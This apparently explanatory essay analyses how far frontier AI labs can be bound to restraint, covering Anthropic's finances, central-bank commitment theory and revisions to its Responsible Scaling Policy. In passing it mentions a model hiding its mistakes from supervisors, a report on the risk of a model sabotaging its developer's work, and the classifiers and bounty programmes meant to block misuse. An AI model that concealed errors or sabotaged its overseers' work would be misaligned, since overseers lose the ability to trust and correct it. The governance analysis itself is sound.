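# Binding Restraints in AI Labs: Hard Limits, Enforced Defaults and Bodies with Veto Power

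## What pushes AI labs towards capability, and what counts as a binding constraint

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet, makes Gemini. All three gain money and standing by making their models more capable, but they have also promised to hold back in some circumstances, for instance if a model could help someone build a biological weapon and the company had no adequate safeguards.

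A lab can drop some such promises by editing a web page. To drop others, it would need an outside body's consent or would have to accept a financial loss, a delay or damage to its reputation. A *binding constraint* is a limit that the people it restrains cannot lift alone, or can lift only with significant loss or delay.

### From training to release, and who decides

AI labs need computing power, or compute, to start work on a model, and they have to buy it early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company arranges capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

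Researchers then train the model. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. This can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. In post-training, researchers use examples, feedback and graded tasks to make it follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Staff test what the model can do, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and sometimes bring in outside testers. The lab's own engineers often start using the model at this point, before the public can. Finally, the company offers it through an app, sells access to other businesses, or publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

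A *release gate* is a review that a model must pass before the lab releases it or uses it more widely. A gate that applies only at public release does not restrict training or internal use.

Researchers choose experiments and report results. Executives allocate compute and usually decide whether to release a model. The board of directors can replace the chief executive but seldom votes on a particular model, and shareholders elect the directors. In most startups, investors have strong influence over this chain of decisions. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms ask for board seats and special shares, and use the board to influence senior appointments, budgets and strategy. Google DeepMind answers to its parent company instead. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because a company owned by its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the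 votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust chooses most of the directors.

A board can also have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

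### What rewards speed

Anthropic's papers for its stock market listing in November 2026 give the fullest public view of a frontier lab's finances. The company earned about $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up 1,300% on a year earlier, and roughly 80% of it came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so they can switch quickly when a rival has a better or cheaper model.

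Something like this may have happened over the summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and that price cuts and discounts took some $600 million off the third quarter's growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's and others', but he also mentioned claims that demand dips seasonally, so the cause is uncertain. Even so, an executive who has just seen growth fall will be reluctant to risk releasing the next model late.

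The largest fixed pressure comes from compute. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion, about four-fifths of the total, on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. Its future obligations are far larger. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found $417 billion of deals in the October filing, running for one to 20 years, and a further $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn counted up to $750 billion by including more of the chip leases. The October filing gave no overall total, but an amendment of 10 November gave a total of $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045.

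Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the machines. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of it is due in the 12 months after September 2026. If quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion, the company would bring in about $68 billion over four quarters, slightly less than that bill. It therefore has to grow to pay, and it told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

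A lab could still pause training of its next model and keep selling the current one. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Amodei has said the company plans around a pessimistic growth scenario. But the contracts limit how long a pause could last, because the lab would have to keep paying rent while customers left for rivals' newer models.

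Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with compute, own part of it, and sell competing AI products. Amazon holds nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, as Dina (2026) noted in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

Fundraising rewards the same behaviour, since investors pay for expected growth. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford University's business school said afterwards that the company "has to grow into a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything" (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

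Employees share in that valuation. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price (here $2.91 on average), and 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offering price of $83, Cameron valued these holdings at nearly $250 billion, for a company of about 5,300 people. Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of their new wealth still depended on the future price. The people best placed to notice that a model is unsafe therefore stand to lose a great deal from a delay. However, wealth can also let a worried employee afford to resign, and the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*). Such a pledge weakens the personal motive but does not reduce the rent.

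Prestige is harder to measure. Researchers want to work where the best models are, and a successful launch changes what every competitor's board expects. ChatGPT gained over 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, and Fan and Nguyen date the race among AI startups from that moment. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic has since told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. On that view, falling behind sets a lab back by more than one product cycle, because its rivals' models help build their successors.

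### Why others bear most of the cost of haste

The company keeps most of the revenue from an early release. If the release goes badly wrong, most of the damage falls on others, such as a hospital whose systems an attacker shuts down or people who never used the product.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model three months early earns a lab $2 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the gain. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If the company is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss is $1 billion, so they still expect to gain $1 billion from the early release. Better forecasting would not change this, because they already have the probabilities right but would not pay for most of the harm.

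Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But a prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, and Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote at length about dangers to investors and little about dangers to everyone else.

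Labs do pay for some of the harm they cause, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and their staff are exposed to the same dangers as everyone else. Outsiders also share the benefits of speed. If a model helps to find a medicine a year sooner, patients gain more than the lab charges, so slower is not always better for the public. But neither point gives a lab reason to take into account the full harm of a rare and very large disaster, where restraint matters most.

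### The vocabulary of restraint

A *policy statement* is a published intention that its author can change or ignore without anyone else's consent. For example, Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

A *hard constraint* is a rule that forbids a stated action under stated conditions, whatever other goals the action would serve. For example, a lab might have a rule never to publish the weights of a model that has given testers a workable design for a nerve agent, however much money or goodwill publication would bring. "Hard" describes only the rule's wording, so a hard constraint is not binding if the lab can delete it next week.

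An *enforced default* is an arrangement in which work stops, or a model stays unreleased, unless an authorised person acts. Companies also face enforced defaults outside AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company could not sell shares in its offering until its registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission took effect.

A *veto right* is the power to block a particular decision. Venture capital investors often hold one over certain major actions of the startups they fund. It differs from an enforced default when nobody acts. If a safety committee with a veto stays silent because it is busy, badly informed or afraid of a quarrel, the lab releases the model, whereas under an enforced default the same silence would prevent the release.

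*Appointment power* is the power to choose or remove directors. It influences decisions but can't directly block any of them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, but its shares carry no vote on other shareholder matters.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose but have wide leeway in how they do so. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter's sale. He said an ordinary board could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer, whereas a public benefit board could have considered more than the price. The status therefore protects directors who want to hold back, but it does much less to make other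 directors do so.

### Constraints and alignment research

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. It includes training methods, tests for deception, and techniques for examining how a model works internally. Success would change what a lab can do safely, but limiting what the lab may do while the research is unfinished requires a constraint.

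Drug development has the same division. Chemists try to make a medicine safer, and a separate rule keeps it off the market until trials are complete. The rule is still needed when the chemistry improves, because until the trials end, nobody knows whether the chemists succeeded.

Constraints cannot work without research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, attaches extra requirements to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In November 2026 the company told investors that it might imminently reach that point, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Applying the condition requires someone to measure how much of a lab's progress comes from its models. A poor measurement could leave the safeguards off when the lab needs them, or stop harmless work. Research is also needed to lift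 a constraint safely, because without a test that shows when a danger has passed, a lab can only stay stopped or give up the rule.

Research needs constraints because discovering a fault protects nobody if the company ships the model on schedule anyway. If a team finds that a model hides its mistakes from its supervisors, a constraint can make the company act on the finding and give the team time to work on a repair. The strongest counter-argument is that some faults appear only in the most capable models, so a lab that stops building those models also stops learning about those faults. This is a reason to draft constraints carefully, for example by limiting release or internal use while researchers continue to study the model, but it does not justify letting a lab deploy whatever it has built.

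### Five questions for any design

The same five questions apply to a published promise, a committee and a statute.

1. **What triggers it?** The trigger may be a date, an event or a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become required. A vague trigger leaves room to argue that the moment has not come.
2. **Who decides?** Someone must judge whether the condition holds. It matters whether that person's pay, shares or job depends on the answer.
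3. **Who can undo it?** A rule that executives can rewrite restrains them less than one that needs the consent of a trust, a court or a legislature.
4. **What does undoing it cost?** The *override cost* is what a lab pays, in votes, delay, money or reputation, to set a constraint aside. Any promise to hold back comes under strain as the gain from breaking it grows, so a cost that deterred a small company may not deter one with $900 billion of commitments.
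5. **Who would find out?** A breach that stays secret costs nothing in reputation and gives nobody outside a chance to object. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay on Anthropic's listing, turns on a related problem: who keeps the authority to stop the next model, and whether anyone would notice if they used it.

Google's motto does badly on all five. It had no defined trigger, Google's own managers judged whether they were living up to it, and they could drop it and face only some criticism. Nobody outside Google could have told exactly when the company stopped following it. The rule on share sales does well. Any public offering triggers it, a regulator oversees the process, and the company cannot repeal the law. A company that sold shares early would face legal penalties, and its buyers would be entitled to their money back. Anyone can look up whether a registration is in effect.

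## Why a promise to hold back weakens over time, and what makes it hold

A lab can sincerely promise to hold back and still break the promise two years later. Economists have studied the same problem in governments since the 1970s. They call it *time inconsistency*, meaning that a plan is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it says it will never pay for dams. But people expect that once the houses exist, the government will protect them, because by then protection is the better choice. So they build, and the army's engineers put up the dams. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone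 could copy it. A government that reconsidered each patent at that point would cancel it, and inventors would learn not to count on patents.

The main case in the paper was inflation. In its model, unemployment depends on how far inflation takes people by surprise:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is a positive number for how strongly unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. With a natural rate of 5% and a λ of 0.5, unemployment falls to 3% if everyone expects no inflation and the central bank produces 4%. But workers and firms can see that the bank is tempted to do this, so they expect inflation and build it into wages and prices. The economy settles where inflation is already so high that the bank doesn't want to push it further. By then people expect that inflation, so unemployment is back at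 5%. A bank that had no choice but to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the inflation.

Kydland and Prescott stressed that the policymakers in these examples need not be short-sighted, "stupid or evil". People act early on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government chooses, it can no longer change those actions, so it ignores how expectations of its choice shaped them.

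A lab's promise can fail in the same way. A pledge not to release a dangerous model without safeguards, for example, can help the lab recruit cautious researchers, reassure customers and persuade legislators that they can leave the industry alone. Once those people have acted, the lab has had much of the benefit, and keeping the pledge is mostly a burden. Circumstances can also change, such as when a rival launches a better model. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even without such a change, but an AI lab has to deal with both problems.

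Labs are badly placed to keep their promises from weakening, because they write the promises and judge their own compliance. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), labs define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results, while rivals can undercut any lab that spends more on safety, so labs face pressure to weaken their commitments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. That seems too strong, because people keep many promises that no court would enforce, often because they have arranged things so that breaking them would hurt.

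### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but both men know that once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling proposed that the victim give the kidnapper evidence of some crime of his own. The victim would then risk exposure if he talked, so the kidnapper could believe his promise. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper that reviews such commitment devices, credits Schelling with showing that limiting one's own options can be an advantage, and adds that a commitment has value only if others believe it.

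In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed an example from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the song that lured sailors to their deaths, so he blocked his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. The wax mattered as much as the ropes, because a crew that heard the song would have wanted to steer towards it too. A safety committee whose members own a lot of the company's shares has a similar weakness, because they may be tempted by the same profits that tempt the company to break its promise.

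Elster later came to doubt that constitutions are a form of self-binding, since the people who write them are mostly binding others. Kydland and Prescott suggested that a ruling majority might rationally bind itself by giving up its power to seize private wealth, because people would then save and invest more. A lab's founders may bind themselves to win trust, and they may also want to bind future executives and shareholders who don't share their worries. Those successors will have less loyalty to the rule, so it matters more what they would lose by removing it.

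### When a constraint holds

A constraint holds when

K + pF > G − H

G is what the lab would gain by overriding the constraint. H is the part of the resulting harm that the lab counts, which is usually less than the total. K is the override cost, which the lab is certain to incur. F is a penalty, such as a fine or a lost contract, that the lab faces only if someone catches it, and p is the chance of being caught.

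For example, a lab might make its plans when G is $400 million and H is $600 million. Releasing the model would leave the lab $200 million worse off, so it intends to wait and would do so without any constraint. A promise to wait is sincere at this stage and costs the lab nothing. Then a rival launches, customers start to leave, and G rises to $900 million. The model is as dangerous as before, but releasing it would now bring the lab a net gain of $300 million. The constraint holds only if K + pF exceeds that amount.

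| Design (invented figures) | K | p | F | K + pF | Holds when G = 9 and H = 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise on the lab's website | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| The same promise, with an outside inspector | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.3 | No |
| Inspector and a larger penalty | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Promise that only an outside trust can waive | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | Yes |

The inspector alone is not enough here, because the lab can afford the penalty. If G grew further, to 15 for example, K + pF would have to exceed 9, and all four designs would fail. A constraint can therefore weaken as revenue rises over several years, even if its wording stays the same.

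H can also shrink. After a rival has released a similar model, holding back may prevent less harm, which is one reason races between labs weaken promises. Executives under pressure may also talk themselves into a lower estimate of H. If H fell from 6 to 4, the lab would gain 5 by overriding, and again none of the four designs would hold.

The condition wrongly treats a lab as a single person. A chief executive whose standing depends on a launch may not mind if the company pays a fine eighteen months later, so K and F need to fall on the people who decide. K and F are also hard to create. *Conditional Recall* notes that contracts leave things out and cost a lot to enforce, and that reputation works only where others can monitor accurately and the party being monitored is patient.

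### Giving the decision to someone else

Another approach is to change who weighs G against H. Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) showed that a society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the society does. His *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, presented in December 1986, explains why politicians would keep such a banker. Once firms and workers have signed their contracts, Congress wants lower interest rates and complains when he refuses. But it reappoints him, because people expect less inflation when they know he will be in charge.

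A safety committee with a veto works by the same logic. If its members put the harm at 12 when management puts it at 6, they will refuse a release worth 9 without any threat of a fine. This works only if the members' priorities really do differ from management's. One critic of Rogoff, the economist Matthew Canzoneri, objected that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff answered that certainty isn't necessary, since a candidate's career, friends and past statements are all evidence of what the candidate wants. He also favoured long terms of office, which give the banker more reason to care about later consequences.

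### The evidence from central banks

Central banks provide much better statistics on delegation than AI labs can, because many countries have delegated to them to different degrees over decades. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 developed countries between 1955 and 1988. It scored each central bank for independence on a scale up to 4 by averaging earlier indexes, which drew on laws about who appoints the bank's governors, who has the final say on policy and whether the bank must lend to the government. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and averaged 3.0% and 3.2% inflation. Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5%, and New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6%.

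Carlstrom and Fuerst (2006), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, reprinted these figures and found that the index accounted for 71% of the variation in inflation, which implies a correlation of about −0.84. Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control of the bank affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, which suggests that the restraint did not harm them.

Later evidence that independence lowers inflation is weaker. For 26 economies between 1988 and 2000, Carlstrom and Fuerst found almost the same slope, but the index explained only 23% of the variation, a correlation of about −0.48. Most of the banks had become independent by then, which left fewer differences to study. The Congressional Research Service, in *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007), pointed out that Alesina and Summers had relied on scatter diagrams, without controlling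 for other causes or testing for significance. It also described a 1997 study by Jeffrey Fuhrer in which the link was no longer significant after he controlled for other economic conditions. In a 1996 survey, 15 of 17 studies found that independence lowered inflation, but in a 2001 survey of 30 newer studies, only 15 did. However, Klomp and de Haan did find a significant effect when they pooled 59 studies in 2010, according to Parkin's *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes* (2012).

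The measurements are also unreliable. One well-known index ranked Japan's central bank near the bottom, while another ranked it level with the US Federal Reserve. Japan had the lowest inflation of the 18 countries in the Congressional Research Service's table for the 1980s, so it counts against the theory on the first index and roughly fits it on the second.

*Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995) argues that central banks are independent where a powerful financial sector already opposes inflation and will defend the bank when its policies hurt. Without such defenders, Posen argues, granting independence would have little effect in the long run. If Posen is right, a safety board may appear to work at a lab whose founders and staff already wanted caution, but do little at a lab that copies the same legal documents without that support.

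Studies of reforms partly answer this, because they compare a country with its own past. *The Effects of Central Bank Independence and Inflation Targeting On Macroeconomic Performance* (Parkin, 2014) followed 26 advanced economies from 1980 to 2011 and found that inflation fell when central banks became more independent, with no effect on output or unemployment. But a country that has lost patience with inflation may both reform its central bank and tolerate high interest rates, so the reform may not be the only cause of the fall. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that reforms reduced inflation in countries with intermediate checks on politicians, and had little or no effect where those checks were weak or already strong. Garriga and Rodriguez were more optimistic, finding that greater legal independence goes with lower inflation in developing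 countries.

The Congressional Research Service concluded that, in rich countries, lower inflation was most clearly linked to limits on central bank lending to the government, while rules that shielded the governing board from politics had little measurable effect. A limit on lending is closer to a hard constraint than to appointment power, so this finding is awkward for labs that rely on who chooses the directors. The earliest research gave more weight to appointments. Parkin and his co-author Robin Bade found that inflation was distinctly lower only where the bank had the final say over monetary policy and the government did not choose all its directors, but only two of their 12 countries, Germany and Switzerland, met both conditions.

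Clear goals also seem to help. Parkin found that adopting an inflation target did more than independence. The Reserve Bank of Australia's 2017 speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* describes research in which results were better when someone else set a central bank's goal and the bank was free to choose its methods. For a lab, this would mean a safety committee that decides whether a model meets a standard but cannot rewrite the standard.

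### Who can take the decision back

McCallum (1995) raised a more basic objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, arguing that contracts between a government and its central bank do not remove the motive for inconsistency but "merely relocate it". A government that cannot resist creating inflation has the same reason to overrule a central banker who refuses to.

In the worked example, the committee blocks the release because it puts the harm at 12. Management still puts the harm at 6 and expects a net gain of 3 from the release, so it has to ask whether it would lose more than 3 by removing the committee or changing its powers. The condition therefore applies to whoever can revoke the arrangement, whether a company or a government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how a 2023 US order required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the government,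 and this oversight disappeared when the administration changed.

Rogoff had already considered that an independent central bank might be a "mere veil" and thought that nobody could dismiss the possibility lightly. He answered that a charter can still be useful if revoking it takes time, as it does when a legislature must hold hearings and debates. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied directly to McCallum that political institutions can slow the renegotiation of a delegation, reduce the gain from it or prevent it. They gave the example of the European Central Bank, whose independence rests on a treaty that can change only if every member state agrees. Kydland and Prescott had made a simpler proposal, that new policy rules take effect only after two years, except in emergencies.

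A delay can reduce G as well as raise K. Suppose that half the gain from answering a rival's launch comes in the first six months. If the lab must announce an override and then wait six months, G falls from 9 to 4.5, below the harm of 6 that the lab counts, so it no longer wants to go ahead. The announcement also makes discovery certain, and the wait gives employees, customers and legislators time to object.

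But this works only if the gain is short-lived. Surprise inflation raises employment only briefly, so even a short delay removes much of the temptation. For a lab that expects to fall behind permanently, G would hardly shrink during the wait.

Someone must also be willing to use a delay. Rogoff observed that if a legislature were unanimous about reversing its central bank, nobody would want to stall. OpenAI's board came close to that position when nearly all the staff opposed its decision to fire Sam Altman.

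### The price of rigidity

If K + pF were large enough, any constraint would hold, including a mistaken one. Suppose the lab has a rule against releasing any model that passes a certain biology test. It then learns that the test covers only textbook knowledge and that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. The true H is 1 instead of 6. With a rival on the market and G at 9, releasing the model is worth 9 - 1 = 8.

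If K + pF is 4, the lab accepts that loss, releases the model and is still 4 better off. If K + pF is 10, the rule holds. The lab gives up 8 and its customers go without a useful product, but nobody is any safer.

With these figures, a K + pF between 3 and 8 would stop the dangerous release and permit the harmless one. Rogoff similarly found that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A central banker who cared only about inflation would keep prices steady but leave employment more variable after large shocks, and might refuse to help a country fund urgent war preparations.

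The lab estimates H itself, which is a problem because it does so when it most wants a low number. A lab losing customers can say that the test was faulty. Writing the exceptions in advance is also hard. Rogoff thought that nobody could foresee every contingency, that a vague escape clause would invite abuse, and that outsiders would struggle to check compliance with a very detailed one. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them.

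McCallum argued that flexibility and commitment need not conflict, because a central bank can respond to shocks without allowing more inflation on average. Similarly, a lab could keep a strict standard and let people with no stake in the launch replace a faulty test. They would need enough access and expertise to recognise a faulty test, and they would sometimes be wrong, but they would not gain by finding fault with a test.

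Rules can also be too weak. If a lab's rule covers only biological weapons and its testers discover that a model can shut down power grids, a year-long amendment procedure would delay adding attacks on power grids to the rule. The drafters can avoid this by letting the lab tighten a rule at once and requiring notice and outside consent only to loosen it. Some changes both tighten and loosen a rule, such as replacing one test with another, and someone other than the lab's management would have to decide which procedure applies.

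## Capability thresholds and promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. It was based on *if-then commitments*. If a model gains a specified dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and if they are not ready, it must stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

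The company makes such a commitment before it knows how much it would lose by stopping. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by someone who helped the nonprofit evaluator METR develop the idea in 2023, lists a "forcing function" as the first goal of these commitments. Engineers who want to train the next model need the safeguards finished first, so safety work gets staff and money that might otherwise go to the next launch.

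### How an if-then commitment works

To set a threshold, a lab first names a capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

Next, the lab tests for it. Testers give the model questions and tasks and must try hard to get its best work, for example by letting it reason step by step or by keeping the best of many attempts. An attacker would do the same, so weak testing makes a model look safer than it is.

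Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that reaches the weapons threshold above needs the third level, ASL-3. ASL-3 includes classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and guards the model's weights against theft.

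The last step is to stop if the safeguards are not ready. Only this step can make a lab give up a launch, so it is the real test of the commitment. Anthropic has not had to take it at the weapons threshold. The company switched on ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had done this at reasonable cost and that the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers.

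### The 2023 promise and its first revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic later described this commitment as applying whether or not other developers did the same.

The first version also required Anthropic to repeat its tests every three months, or sooner if a model's *effective compute* grew fourfold. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, they should give a warning at 10. A model that passed at 9 units would be tested again by 36, so the lab would still learn of the danger before the model reached 60.

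Anthropic fell short of some of these rules within a year. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tasks without changing the policy, and left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because nobody could predict it with confidence. The company judged that these lapses had put the safety of its models at no more than minimal risk.

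These were small breaches, and Anthropic reported them itself. But version 2.0, which it published at the same time, resolved several of them by relaxing the rule. The three-month interval became six months, and informal estimates replaced the numerical buffer. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. That is a reasonable response to tests that go out of date, but it leaves more to staff judgement.

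Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the classifiers, and that few employees could steal a model. Both revisions kept the core promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

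### What version 3.0 removed

Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, that promise is no longer unconditional. Anthropic now keeps two lists. One contains the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do. The other contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of these industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

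The gap between the lists is widest for the most dangerous models. One threshold covers a model that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon, with consequences comparable to or worse than Covid-19's. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, while its own promise is for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering a wider range of uses. It wrote ASL-3 mainly with less skilled attackers in mind.

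Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Second, government had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Here it cited RAND, a research organisation that grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale. The top level is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND describes it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that a careful lab that paused alone might leave the world less safe.

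The second and third reasons, which concern cost and outside help, were both foreseeable. Anthropic says it knew in 2023 that a single company probably couldn't achieve the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would have stepped in by the time it needed them. The original promise therefore depended on government action but didn't say so.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

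The policy now describes three situations involving competitors, and Anthropic promises a delay in two of them.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
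| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs | Anthropic judges its rivals' safeguards as best it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No promise to delay |

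"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help make weapons but not automate AI research would not trigger either promise.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months away from a highly capable model, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise does not apply. The second applies only if every competitor is careful, and one is not. Anthropic would be free to go ahead, even though a promise to stop would matter most in this kind of race.

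Even where the promises apply, they depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' secret projects. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation the promises cover has arisen.

Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may also pause for other reasons. In November 2026 it did so, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This freedom helps executives who already want to pause, but it does not require anyone to do so.

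### Why thresholds are hard to measure

Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing a written test does not show that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

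Anthropic has applied the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. But it added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Such caution would be much harder to sustain if doubt meant halting a training run rather than publishing a report.

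The current threshold for AI research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power normally triples in a year and efficiency also triples, effective compute grows ninefold. A lab moving at double speed would therefore increase its effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling each researcher's output might not be enough to reach that pace.

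Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Version 3.1 clarified that "double" referred to progress rather than researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, in July, excluded cases in which progress stays level only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, however slow progress would have been without AI. Anthropic argued that a level trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. The argument makes sense, but the change also removed one way of crossing the threshold as the company was getting close to it.

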